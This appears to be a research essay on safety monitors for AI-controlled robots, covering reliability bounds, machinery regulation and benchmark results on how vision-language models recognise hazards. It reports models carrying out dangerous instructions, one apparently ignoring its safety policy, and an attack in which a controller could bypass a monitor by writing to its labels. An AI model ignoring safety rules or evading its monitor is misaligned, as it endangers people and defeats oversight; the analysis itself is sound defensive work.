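A defender of these monitors can reply that the enforcement code is still small. Wika and Knight's *A Safety Kernel Architecture* proposes a safety kernel so that engineers can verify properties of the kernel rather than of a large body of application software. The same benefit applies here because the controller stays outside the trusted base. A user who persuades the planner to do something harmful has not changed the enforcement code. If bleach ends up in a glass, investigators can rule out most of the software and start by checking the labels.

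But the guarantee becomes much weaker when the enforcement code depends on a labeller, and a result from reliability theory shows by how much. *Reasoning about the Reliability* considers systems with two channels, one of which may be perfect, and extends the analysis to monitored systems. Let p_A be the probability that the first channel fails on a given occasion, and let p_B be the probability that the second channel is imperfect, meaning that it could ever fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the second can fail only if it is imperfect. Hence

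probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B

Suppose the controller, as the first channel, proposes a dangerous action on one occasion in 1,000, and experts put the chance of an error in the proof of the monitor, the second channel, at one in 1,000. The probability of an accident is then at most one in a million. Nobody has to measure how often the two fail together, because a perfect monitor never fails, even in cases that are hard for the controller.

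A monitor that contains a neural labeller is certainly imperfect, so p_B, the probability of imperfection, is 1, and the bound is the same as if the robot had no monitor. Such a monitor may still prevent most accidents, but showing this requires measuring how it performs when the controller goes wrong.

Another approach is to identify only a limited set of objects. A hospital store that stocks 12 cleaning products, for example, could use a detector for those 12. Its specification might require it to identify each product in at least 9,999 of 10,000 presentations, with the product in its original container, 30 centimetres to a metre away, in normal room light. Safety laser scanners already have similar specifications, which state how small and dark an object they must detect and from how far away. Engineers still cannot prove that the detector meets its specification, but they can test it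 and can tell when the robot is working outside the specified conditions.

This reply largely works in places where somebody controls what is brought in. In a home, it fails when someone pours bleach into a lemonade bottle. The detector finds none of its 12 products, yet it has met its specification. The designer could forbid the robot to pour anything the detector does not recognise as safe, but that rule would also fail for the lemonade bottle if the detector recognises drinks by their packaging.

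Zheng and colleagues recommend a written contract for the labeller's output that includes the conditions under which a label is reliable, an estimate of its uncertainty, and an "unknown" label for when those conditions don't hold. For example, the labeller could return "unknown" for any bottle without a seal, which would help with the lemonade, but whatever decides when to return "unknown" must then be trusted too.

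### The trusted base of two monitors

The tables below list the components that must be trusted, to show where proofs can help. A component is "provable" if engineers could prove that it meets its specification, and "testable" if trials could bound its failure rate under stated conditions. It is "neither" if it has no adequate specification or if there is no stable set of conditions from which to draw the trials.

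The first inventory is for the filter by Brunke and colleagues and the property "the robot never carries a full cup of water over a laptop".

| Component or assumption | Fault that could break the property | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera and calibration | The laptop appears in the wrong place | Testable |
| Segmentation network | The laptop and the table become one object | Testable |
| CLIP, which names the objects | The laptop becomes a "tray" | Testable for a fixed list of objects, otherwise neither |
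| Description of the held object | A request omits that the cup is full | Neither |
| GPT-4o, which names the dangers | The answer for laptops omits "above" | Testable for a fixed list of pairs, otherwise neither |
| Shape fitted to the laptop | A corner sticks out of the shape | Provable |
| Barrier filter | A command that breaks the condition passes | Provable |
| Joint encoders, motors and model of the arm | The arm does not move as commanded | Testable |
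| Static scene | Someone slides the laptop under the cup | Neither |

The fitted shape counts as provable because a short program can check that every measured point of the laptop lies inside it. The check can't account for a corner of the laptop that the camera never saw. The table doesn't list the person or network that steers the arm, because the design's achievement is that neither has to be trusted.

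The second inventory is for RoboGuard and the property "the robot never enters a private room".

| Component or assumption | Fault that could break the property | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The household's rule | The wording leaves out the guest room | Neither |
| Labels on the map | The bedroom has the label "office" | Testable in a known building |
| Connections on the map | A route through the bedroom is missing | Testable |
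| Language model that writes the constraints | The bedroom does not count as private | Testable for a fixed map, otherwise neither |
| Conversion of formulas to automata | The automaton accepts a forbidden plan | Provable |
| Search for a permitted plan | The search returns a plan that the automaton rejects | Provable |
| Navigation skills and position estimate | The robot strays through a doorway | Testable |

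The planner is absent from this table for the same reason.

Neither trusted base can be verified as it stands, but the private-room monitor's is more likely to become verifiable. Rooms seldom change, so a person can check once that the constraint for room 3 is correct and then freeze it, and the language model that wrote it no longer has to be trusted. If the household also drew the line across the doorway by hand, the labels would not have to be trusted either. A table or kitchen counter gets new objects every day, so a frozen list of dangerous combinations would soon be out of date.

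Both monitors also need a computer that runs them correctly and protects them from the controller. Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor applies to the labeller too. If the controller can write to the list of labels, the adversary in the thought experiment can get past the monitor without changing the enforcement code.

### What failure-free trials can show

For components that engineers can test but not prove, the evidence is statistical. Suppose that a labeller misses each unsafe case with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it passes n unsafe cases without a miss is

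(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the labeller's miss rate p is larger than 3/n, the probability of n trials without a miss is below e⁻³, or about 5%. After n trials without a miss, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. To show that the labeller misses no more than 1 in 10,000 unsafe cases, they need about 30,000 trials without a miss. Safe cases don't count towards this total, because they contain no hazard to miss.

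The labeller's true miss rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the labeller would average three misses in 30,000 trials and pass only 5% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. If engineers see one miss, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

A test on this scale is laborious but possible. If a technician takes five minutes to set up each scene, 30,000 scenes take 2,500 hours, somewhat more than a working year. Testing the whole chain at once takes fewer trials than testing each stage separately. Suppose the chain has four learned stages, and an error in any of them breaks the property. To show an overall error rate of 1 in 10,000 by testing the stages separately, engineers would have to show a rate of 1 in 40,000 for each, which takes about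 120,000 failure-free trials per stage.

The trials must also be independent. A labeller that misreads a particular bottle will probably misread it from most angles. If a team photographs 300 bottles 100 times each, it has 30,000 images but perhaps little more than 300 independent trials, which support a limit of only about 1%.

Even a perfect test result applies only to the conditions from which the team drew its trials. Suppose a labeller misses 1 unsafe case in 10,000, and a supermarket then introduces a bleach bottle that looks like a soft drink. If the new bottle makes up 1% of the unsafe cases and the labeller misses it half the time, the overall miss rate rises to about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the tested limit, even though the robot has not changed. New lighting, a move to another country or an update to the network can have the same effect. Joint encoders are much less exposed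 to this problem because they measure only the robot itself.

The estimate also doesn't hold against someone who looks for the labeller's weak spots. Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", groups of experts whom organisations asked to break into their computers. If a team failed, he wrote, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. At the time, no team was known to have failed. Engineers can learn more about everyday errors from random trials, because the trials resemble everyday use. But they can learn little from them about what happens when a person tries bottle after bottle until the robot makes a mistake.

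### Failure rates in machinery standards

ISO 13849-1, the main international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from level a to level e. Each level covers a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The table gives the upper limit for four of the levels and how much failure-free operation it would take to show, by testing alone and with 95% confidence, that a safety function stays below that limit.

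| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| c | 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 114 |
| d | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,422 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, set level d as the default for a robot's safety functions. A fleet of 1,000 robots working continuously could accumulate the necessary 3 million hours in about four months. But somebody would have to notice every dangerous failure, and a robot that mistakes bleach for water records the pour as successful.

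To convert a miss rate per case into a failure rate per hour, we also need to know how often the controller proposes something unsafe. If it does so once in 100 hours and the labeller misses 1 unsafe case in 10,000, there will be one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is at the limit for level d. If the controller does so once an hour, the same labeller will allow one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, which is at the limit for level a. A manufacturer who claims level d based on one unsafe proposal in 100 hours is therefore relying on the controller as well as the monitor. An update that makes the controller propose unsafe actions more often would invalidate the claim, even if the monitor stayed the same.

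The hourly figures mainly concern random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, so they are also a poor measure of a labeller's errors. For software errors, ISO 13849-1 relies on engineers to write a specification, design and review the program, and test it against the specification. When a labeller mistakes bleach for water, no part has worn out, and the program may contain no bug in the ordinary sense. Good test results alone would not satisfy the standard, because the process also requires a specification, which the labeller lacks.

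### Learned safety components in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which covers software and AI in machines, will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Following a harmonised standard gives a manufacturer a legal presumption of conformity. In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, reported that no harmonised standards under the regulation addressed AI yet. ISO 13849 and ISO 10218 therefore do not give manufacturers a recognised way to certify a trained network under the new regulation.

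The regulation singles out some learned components for stricter treatment. EUbusiness reports that six categories of machinery will need third-party certification. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the items subject to enhanced assessment.

It is unclear whether a labeller counts as "self-evolving" if its maker freezes the network before sale. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because the network evolved during training and the results appear during operation. On that reading, most machine-learning safety components would need the stricter assessment. However, the regulation's general principles, as quoted by IBF Solutions, require manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour.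 That wording fits a network that keeps learning after sale better than a frozen one. Excluding frozen networks therefore seems the more natural reading, but it would exempt them from this category whatever their size, although their errors are no easier to specify.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It removed machinery from the full high-risk regime of the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add the corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards under the Machinery Regulation are available, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act.

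The new definition of a safety component is close to that of a trusted computing base. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a safety component is any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. AI that serves only convenience or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore could not exempt a labeller by selling it as a feature that helps the robot find mugs if the monitor also uses its labels to keep bleach out of the mugs.

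The legal definition is narrower than the engineering one in that it covers danger to people and property but does not mention privacy. For example, a labeller that recognises bedrooms is in the trusted base for the rule "never enter a private room", but its failure might not endanger anyone's health.

Under the AI Act, a safety component is a high-risk system only if the product it belongs to requires third-party assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" could therefore decide whether the future delegated acts apply to a frozen labeller, unless the machine needs such an assessment for another reason.

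The AI Act's high-risk requirements cover matters such as risk management, the quality of training and test data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, but they do not set a maximum miss rate. EUROGIP's example is a vision system that detects humans, a narrow detector that engineers can specify and test. The delegated acts would have to define adequate testing for a labeller that must recognise whatever people bring into a kitchen or a laboratory, without a complete list of those things. The Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements will apply from January 2027, more than 18 months before the deadline for those acts.

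## How accurately current models recognise semantic hazards

EU law does not set a maximum miss rate for components that recognise hazards, but researchers have begun to measure miss rates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers. Some benchmarks test whether a robot's controller avoids dangerous tasks without help from a monitor. Others test how well a separate model judges a scene, an instruction or a finished attempt at a task, as a monitor would have to.

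### Skill at safe tasks carries over to dangerous ones

HazardArena, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of matched pairs, contains 51 dangerous tasks in simulated kitchens, offices and apartments. Eleven are electrical, eleven are chemical and nine involve fire. Personal injury, privacy, property and food have five each. The robot might push a fork into a power strip, pour toilet cleaner into a mug or drop chocolate into a dog's bowl. Each dangerous task has safe versions that need the same kind of movement. In one pair, the arm sets a power bank on either a tray or a stove.

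Chen and colleagues used ten of the pairs to test four VLAs. They trained each VLA on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones, then ran each pair about 300 times, half with a safe instruction and half with the unsafe one. As training progressed, the VLAs got better at carrying out both kinds of instruction. One unsafe task was to put something harmful, such as medicine or a battery, into a drinking glass. An early version of the VLA π0 almost never completed this task, while the final version completed it in 34% of its runs. The table gives the averages over the ten pairs for the final versions.

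| VLA | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks that reached the critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The last column counts the runs in which harm was imminent, for instance because the fork had reached the socket, whether or not the arm finished the task. OpenVLA-OFT completed few tasks, safe or unsafe, so its low figure for unsafe tasks probably reflects clumsiness. π0 reached that point in almost twice as many unsafe runs as it completed, so many of its failures seem to have been errors in movement at the last step.

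Chen and colleagues call this pattern hazard amplification. It is less surprising than the name suggests, because none of the demonstrations showed a robot declining a task. The VLAs are based on vision-language models that probably learned that forks don't belong in sockets, but the experiment shows that this knowledge alone is not enough to restrain the arm.

The pattern also appeared on a real robot arm. Chen and colleagues gave π0 five families of tasks, with 100 trials for each instruction. It completed 46.0% of the safe trials and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. In the tasks with a baby doll, it completed the safe handovers in 89% of trials and the dangerous one in 82%.

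They then retrained π0 with added examples in which the arm starts a dangerous task and withdraws before the critical point. On the real arm, this cut completed unsafe trials from 198 to 2 out of 500 without making the arm worse at the safe tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs whose two tasks look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the retraining works when a hazard has an obvious visual or verbal sign but is unreliable without one.

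*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tests VLAs and similar models in scenes where the robot should stay still, such as when a hand is in the way. Before any safety training, the models moved in 95.67% to 100% of the scenes, though even a tiny predicted movement counted as unsafe. Safety training cut one model's rate from 98.92% to 9.67%, ranging from 0.5% for hands to 18% for objects at risk of falling. A robot that never moves would score a perfect 0%, so these rates mean little without a measure of how often the robot still does harmless work.

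### A vision-language model as the monitor

Chen and colleagues also tried adding a separate VLM as a judge while leaving the VLA unchanged. The judge receives the instruction, one camera image and a short tag for the intended action, such as "insert" or "pour". The prompt instructs it to assess whether the next step could cause harm, and it outputs a risk score and a decision to allow or refuse. If the decision is to refuse, the arm holds still. The main judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, took about three seconds per answer, which was too slow to check every movement, so it ran at the start of a task and about every 20 control steps. Its latest answer applied in between.

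This judge caught 83.3% of the unsafe cases and blocked 13.8% of the safe ones. The rates varied widely between categories.

| Hazard | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge caught every fire hazard but also blocked a third of the safe tasks in that category, so a household would struggle to get the robot to cook. It missed every property hazard. In one example, it gave throwing away valuables a risk score of 0.1 out of 1 and allowed it. The prompt covers "harm" but not loss, so the cause may be a missing rule rather than a failure to recognise a ring. An extra sentence in the prompt might help, but the judge would still need information about whether the owner wants the ring.

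Chen and colleagues also removed either the image or the text, and repeated the test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older and smaller model.

| Input | 32B model: caught | 32B model: blocked | 7B model: caught | 7B model: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Text only | 91.6% | 25.0% | 100% | 30.4% |
| Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% | 100% | 100% |

For the larger model, the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate was 70 percentage points with both image and text, and 67 with text alone. Adding the image made the model more permissive on both safe and unsafe cases, but hardly better at telling them apart. With the image alone, its gap was only 12 points, and the smaller model refused everything. The image-only test is somewhat unfair, because a picture of a fork beside a power strip doesn't show what the robot is about to do with the fork.

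The judge's performance thus depended mostly on the words it was given. In HazardArena, the instruction names the objects, and the prompt can also include the name of the task and the simulator's names for both objects, so the judge seldom had to work out what was in a bottle. In a real kitchen, the user may just say "pour that into the glass" without naming the liquid.

The wording of an instruction can also hide its purpose. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that text guards, which screen only the instruction, catch harm that a user states directly but miss most of the implied harm that people recognise.

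### Questions based on hospital records

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called ASIMOV, part of which is based on hospital injury reports. These reports include many hazards that researchers would miss if they invented the examples themselves. They come from NEISS, a US monitoring system that collects about 500,000 reports a year from the emergency departments of around 100 hospitals. A language model turned each report into a short scene, told by the injured person or a bystander, and added instructions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and the students are about to change classes. The model under test has to say whether leaving without putting up a warning sign is undesirable.

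For another part of ASIMOV, the team took ordinary video frames from homes and offices. A VLM suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. The VLM then wrote instructions for the new picture. People voted on the correct answers for about half of the benchmark's 2,273 test instructions.

The best-known result is that a model's answers matched human judgement 84.3% of the time when it followed the best of the written rule sets, which the paper calls constitutions. This figure is the average of two tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro:

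- In the ordinary test, the model scored 87.7% with these rules and 83.6% without any.
- In the adversarial test, the prompt also told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its rules. It scored 80.9% with the rules and 33.6% without.

The rules therefore helped most when the model had been corrupted, and added only about four points in ordinary use. The best rule set had nearly 300,000 characters, but a set of two rules and 929 characters did slightly better in the ordinary test, at 88.8%. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 rule sets, and choosing the best set on the same questions used to score it tends to inflate its score.

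A designer cannot calculate a miss rate from the 84.3%, because it combines misses with false alarms. Many of the pictures were also unnecessary, since the text alone is enough to reject an instruction to swing a chainsaw around. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this and added a small, handmade set of questions that require the picture. Whether "Place finger under this" is dangerous, for example, depends on what "this" is. In a live demonstration, their system correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but in another case it objected to cutting a banana, which it treated as fragile.

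*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* describes a later version, ASIMOV-2.0, which includes video and questions about the effects of actions. It has 319 written scenes, 287 computer-generated videos and 164 computer-generated images. In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly chose the most likely injury in a written scene from four options 92.3% of the time on average. Scores were lower on questions closer to a monitor's job. When the models had to say whether a given action would remove, reduce, increase or not change the risk, the top score was 74%. Only 41 of the 319 actions increased the risk, so even a model that caught all 41 could miss about 7% of such actions in general.

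The models also did worse with video than with text. Accuracy in recognising risks was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 points lower for GPT-5 and modestly lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For another question, the models had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was as much as 0.75 seconds, longer than a knife takes to fall from a kitchen counter to the floor.

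In the image test, the model is given one of the robot's limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and has to point only at objects within that limit. Models violated the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More reasoning before the answer helped, especially in small models, and training on just 200 examples gave one model the lowest violation rate. Small models matter because robots need quick answers, but they generally scored lower, and GPT-5-mini was 20% behind GPT-5 at naming injuries.

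### The newest models

These scores are a year old, and models have improved considerably since then. *ARC* (2026) reports that another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Scores for 2026 models on ASIMOV-2.0 are hard to find, so the best evidence on the newest models comes from tests in which they control robots.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models four unsafe instructions involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate the human-shaped doll in most trials. No model refused any of the other three tasks more than 5% of the time, though these could hurt people in the room, for example by starting a fire. Meanwhile, models are quickly getting better at ordinary robot tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

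A model that rarely refuses dangerous requests may still recognise the danger. For example, it might heat a toaster when told to, but answer correctly if asked whether doing so was dangerous. The low refusal rate is therefore a good reason to have a monitor, but it doesn't measure how well these models would perform as one.

*LEASH* (2026) tests recent models as planners working under a safety policy. On a real arm, four of them (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) each completed 11 of 13 runs safely and caused no harm in the other two. With only 13 runs, each model's true rate of harm could still be about 20%. Grok 4.7 caused harm in five of its 13 runs. It struck the tabletop and the robot's wrist camera, collisions that a geometric monitor can prevent. In simulation, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes appeared to ignore the safety policy, so putting the right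 rule in a model's instructions doesn't ensure that the model applies it.

A model can also report things that aren't there. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes an automated test in which one model looks for weaknesses in another. The attacking model prompted the robot model to point to an object that was not in the scene, and the robot model pointed anyway. If a monitor's labeller made the same mistake, it might record a cup of bleach as the glass of water the user asked for.

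### Recognising what the robot has just done

A monitor that keeps records also has to detect whether the last action worked. LabGuard updates its list of contents after each pour, and SafeGate checks its conditions after every action. If a robot turns a hob's knob and it stops just short of "off", a record that lists the hob as off is dangerous.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources and had 13 models judge whether the robot had succeeded. Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score about 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%. The models did well when the outcome was visible from which object had moved. They scored close to chance when it depended on contact, and none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks such as fitting parts into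 a board. Judging whether a child-proof lid has clicked shut also depends on contact.

When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", which is usually the more dangerous error for a monitor. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. More reasoning may not solve this, because in the one model whose reasoning Navasardyan and colleagues measured, wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones. Cropping the picture to the relevant part raised the best model's score slightly, by 2.3 points.

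FailBench covers only failures of execution, so a robot that pours bleach into a glass counts as a success if that was the instruction. It still shows that published accuracy figures can mislead. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on its developers' own test set, but about 80% of the attempts in that set were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as well. On a balanced sample of 60 attempts, the model labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

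### What these rates would mean in a home

Almost all of a robot's actions in a home are safe. Suppose its monitor checks 1,000 actions a day, one of them unsafe, and performs as Qwen3-VL-32B did on HazardArena.

- It blocks 13.8% of the 999 safe actions, or about 138 a day.
- It misses 16.7% of the unsafe actions, or about one every six days.

Over a 16-hour day, the robot would stop needlessly every seven minutes, and only about one stop in 167 would be justified. Few households would tolerate this. If the robot asked for permission instead of stopping, people would soon approve its requests without reading them.

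Making hazards rarer would not reduce the false stops. If the controller proposed something unsafe only once a month, the monitor would miss a hazard about every six months but still make 138 false stops a day. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 13.8% to 0.1% to bring that down to one a day.

The misses are also far too frequent by the standards of machine safety. One missed hazard every six days is about seven per 1,000 hours, or 70 times the limit for performance level a, the lowest level in ISO 13849-1.

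The estimate of 138 false stops is probably too high, because the tasks in the safe half of HazardArena closely resemble dangerous ones, while much of a household robot's work, such as folding towels, does not. If nine in ten actions were so plainly harmless that the judge never blocked them, about 14 false stops a day would remain. Newer models might do better.

The miss rate is more likely to be too low than too high. Most of HazardArena's dangers are familiar ones, such as a fork in a socket, and the judge was given the objects' names. Suppose a recogniser has to supply those names and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the judge needs both names to be right, the share of hazards caught falls from 83% to 75%, and the robot misses one about every four days. ASIMOV-2.0 also has fewer ambiguous scenes than a home would, because it excludes those on which the human raters disagreed. And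 a judge that receives only one picture and one instruction has no information about what somebody poured into the bucket ten minutes earlier.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of hazards. The judge caught none of the unsafe property cases, but an average of about 90% in the other six categories. In a home where half of the unsafe actions involved throwing away things that people wanted to keep, it would catch about 45% of unsafe actions and miss one roughly every other day.

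Errors in a home will also repeat, because Chen and colleagues set their judge to give stable answers. If it mistakes the cleaner in a decorative bottle for a drink on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. "One miss every six days" is therefore an average over many homes, some of which might never have a miss while others might have the same one every day.

FailBench shows that a model's accuracy can drop when the setting changes. Guardian, another model trained to detect robot failures, scored 85% and 74% on two collections of recordings from its developers. On the other eleven collections that included both successes and failures, it averaged 60%, below the 64% averaged by the general model it was trained from.

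A household could measure the false alarm rate within a few days by having someone supervise the robot while the monitor records its decisions without stopping it. Measuring the miss rate would take much longer. If there were one unsafe action a day, the monitor would have to go about 300 days without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%.

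## Whether the monitor fails in the same cases as the controller

Benchmarks measure a monitor's miss rate on unsafe cases that researchers chose. In a home, the monitor has to catch the cases in which its own controller goes wrong, and these may be the ones it handles worst. Sceptics who call a learned monitor as unreliable as the controller often run together three claims:

- The monitor makes errors.
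- Its errors coincide with the controller's.
- The same input can mislead both.

Learned monitors make errors, and how many accidents result depends on whether those errors coincide with the controller's. A monitor that misses one unsafe action in five prevents 80% of accidents if its misses are unrelated to the controller's errors, but none if the only unsafe actions the controller proposes are ones the monitor misses.

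A misleading input can cause the controller and the monitor to fail in the same case. If somebody has poured bleach into a lemonade bottle, the controller may propose to pour a drink from it, and the monitor may approve this because the label misleads it too. This is a common-cause failure, since both components fail for the same reason. An input that misleads both need not cause an accident, though. If steam hides the glass from both, the controller may find nothing to pour into and stop. Errors can also coincide without a common cause, such as when the controller loses track of a lit hob during a long task and nobody gave the monitor a rule about hobs.

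### The chance that both fail

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why teams working independently can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. They defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another.

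The extended model also fits a robot. For each case x, let θ_C(x) be the probability that the controller proposes something unsafe, and θ_M(x) the probability that the monitor would pass it. Let p_C and p_M be the averages of these over all cases. Then

probability that both fail = p_C × p_M + Cov(θ_C, θ_M)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the controller also tend to be hard for the monitor, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. The formula assumes that, within a single case, any remaining randomness in the controller's output is unrelated to any in the monitor's.

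In the following example, one case in ten is hard for both.

| Cases | Share of cases | Controller fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

If the monitor and controller failed independently, both would fail in 0.35% of cases (5.9% of 5.9%). The true figure is seven times higher, and the covariance accounts for the difference. A test on randomly chosen cases would correctly measure the monitor's miss rate as 5.9%. But about 85% of the controller's failures are in hard cases, so the monitor misses 43% of the unsafe actions the controller proposes.

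Eckhardt and Lee proved that programs from the same population fail independently only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. For two such programs, the covariance of their failures equals the variance of difficulty across inputs, which cannot be negative, so they fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, still describes independent failure as possible but probably unlikely.

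When the monitor and controller use different methods, the covariance can be negative. Suppose a different tenth of the cases is hard for the monitor, and the rest of the example is unchanged. Each component still fails 5.9% of the time, but both now fail in only 0.11% of cases, about a third of what independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller showed that joint failures can, in theory, be rarer than independence predicts.

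The covariance also depends on how good the controller is. A controller that carried out every dangerous instruction would fail equally often in easy and hard cases, so the covariance would be zero. The VLAs in HazardArena were trained without examples of a robot declining a task, so the judge's miss rate of 16.7% may be a fair estimate for controllers like them. That rate is probably too low for a controller that already declines to put a fork in a socket and fails mainly on obscure hazards. As controllers improve, the same monitor may catch a smaller share of their remaining errors.

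### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of independence. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

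Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together in two of the tests.

In one pair, version 8, from Virginia, failed in 323 tests, and version 20, from California, also failed in every one of them. Version 20 was right in 99.9% of all tests, but as a monitor it could not have corrected any of version 8's failures.

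The students had not copied from each other, and Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which researchers had debugged in an earlier experiment. About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program, and these shared faults came from subtle points in the problem. For example, three points are on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. The student with the most real-time programming experience wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

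Knight and Leveson warn that their result might not extend to other programs, and they do not conclude that redundancy is useless. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) uses the same data to show that a pair of programs is on average ten to a hundred times more reliable than a single one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, also find clear evidence of some benefit but no agreement on how much. The average is little help in certifying a particular pair, because that pair could be versions 8 and 20.

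### A second channel that may be perfect

One kind of monitor removes the need to estimate the covariance. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, examined a problem from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The plant has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design fault.

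For such a pair they proved the bound p_A × p_B given earlier, where p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails and p_B is the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The two probabilities can be multiplied because imperfection is a property of the whole design and does not vary with the demand. A failure of the complex channel on a hard demand therefore gives no information about whether the simple channel is imperfect. The probability that the simple channel fails on a given demand could not be used in place of p_B, because it depends on how hard that demand is.

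In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restrict the bound to channels simple enough to be possibly perfect, so it does not apply to a learned monitor. Engineers who use such a monitor have to use the formula that includes the covariance and estimate it for their own robot.

Even a monitor that has been proved correct can share a wrong assumption with the system it guards. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, for failures with a common cause, to their estimate of the probability that the whole system fails. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for failure of the complex channel and one in 100 for imperfection of the simple one. Multiplying the last two gives one in 100,000, and adding C brings the total to about two in 100,000.

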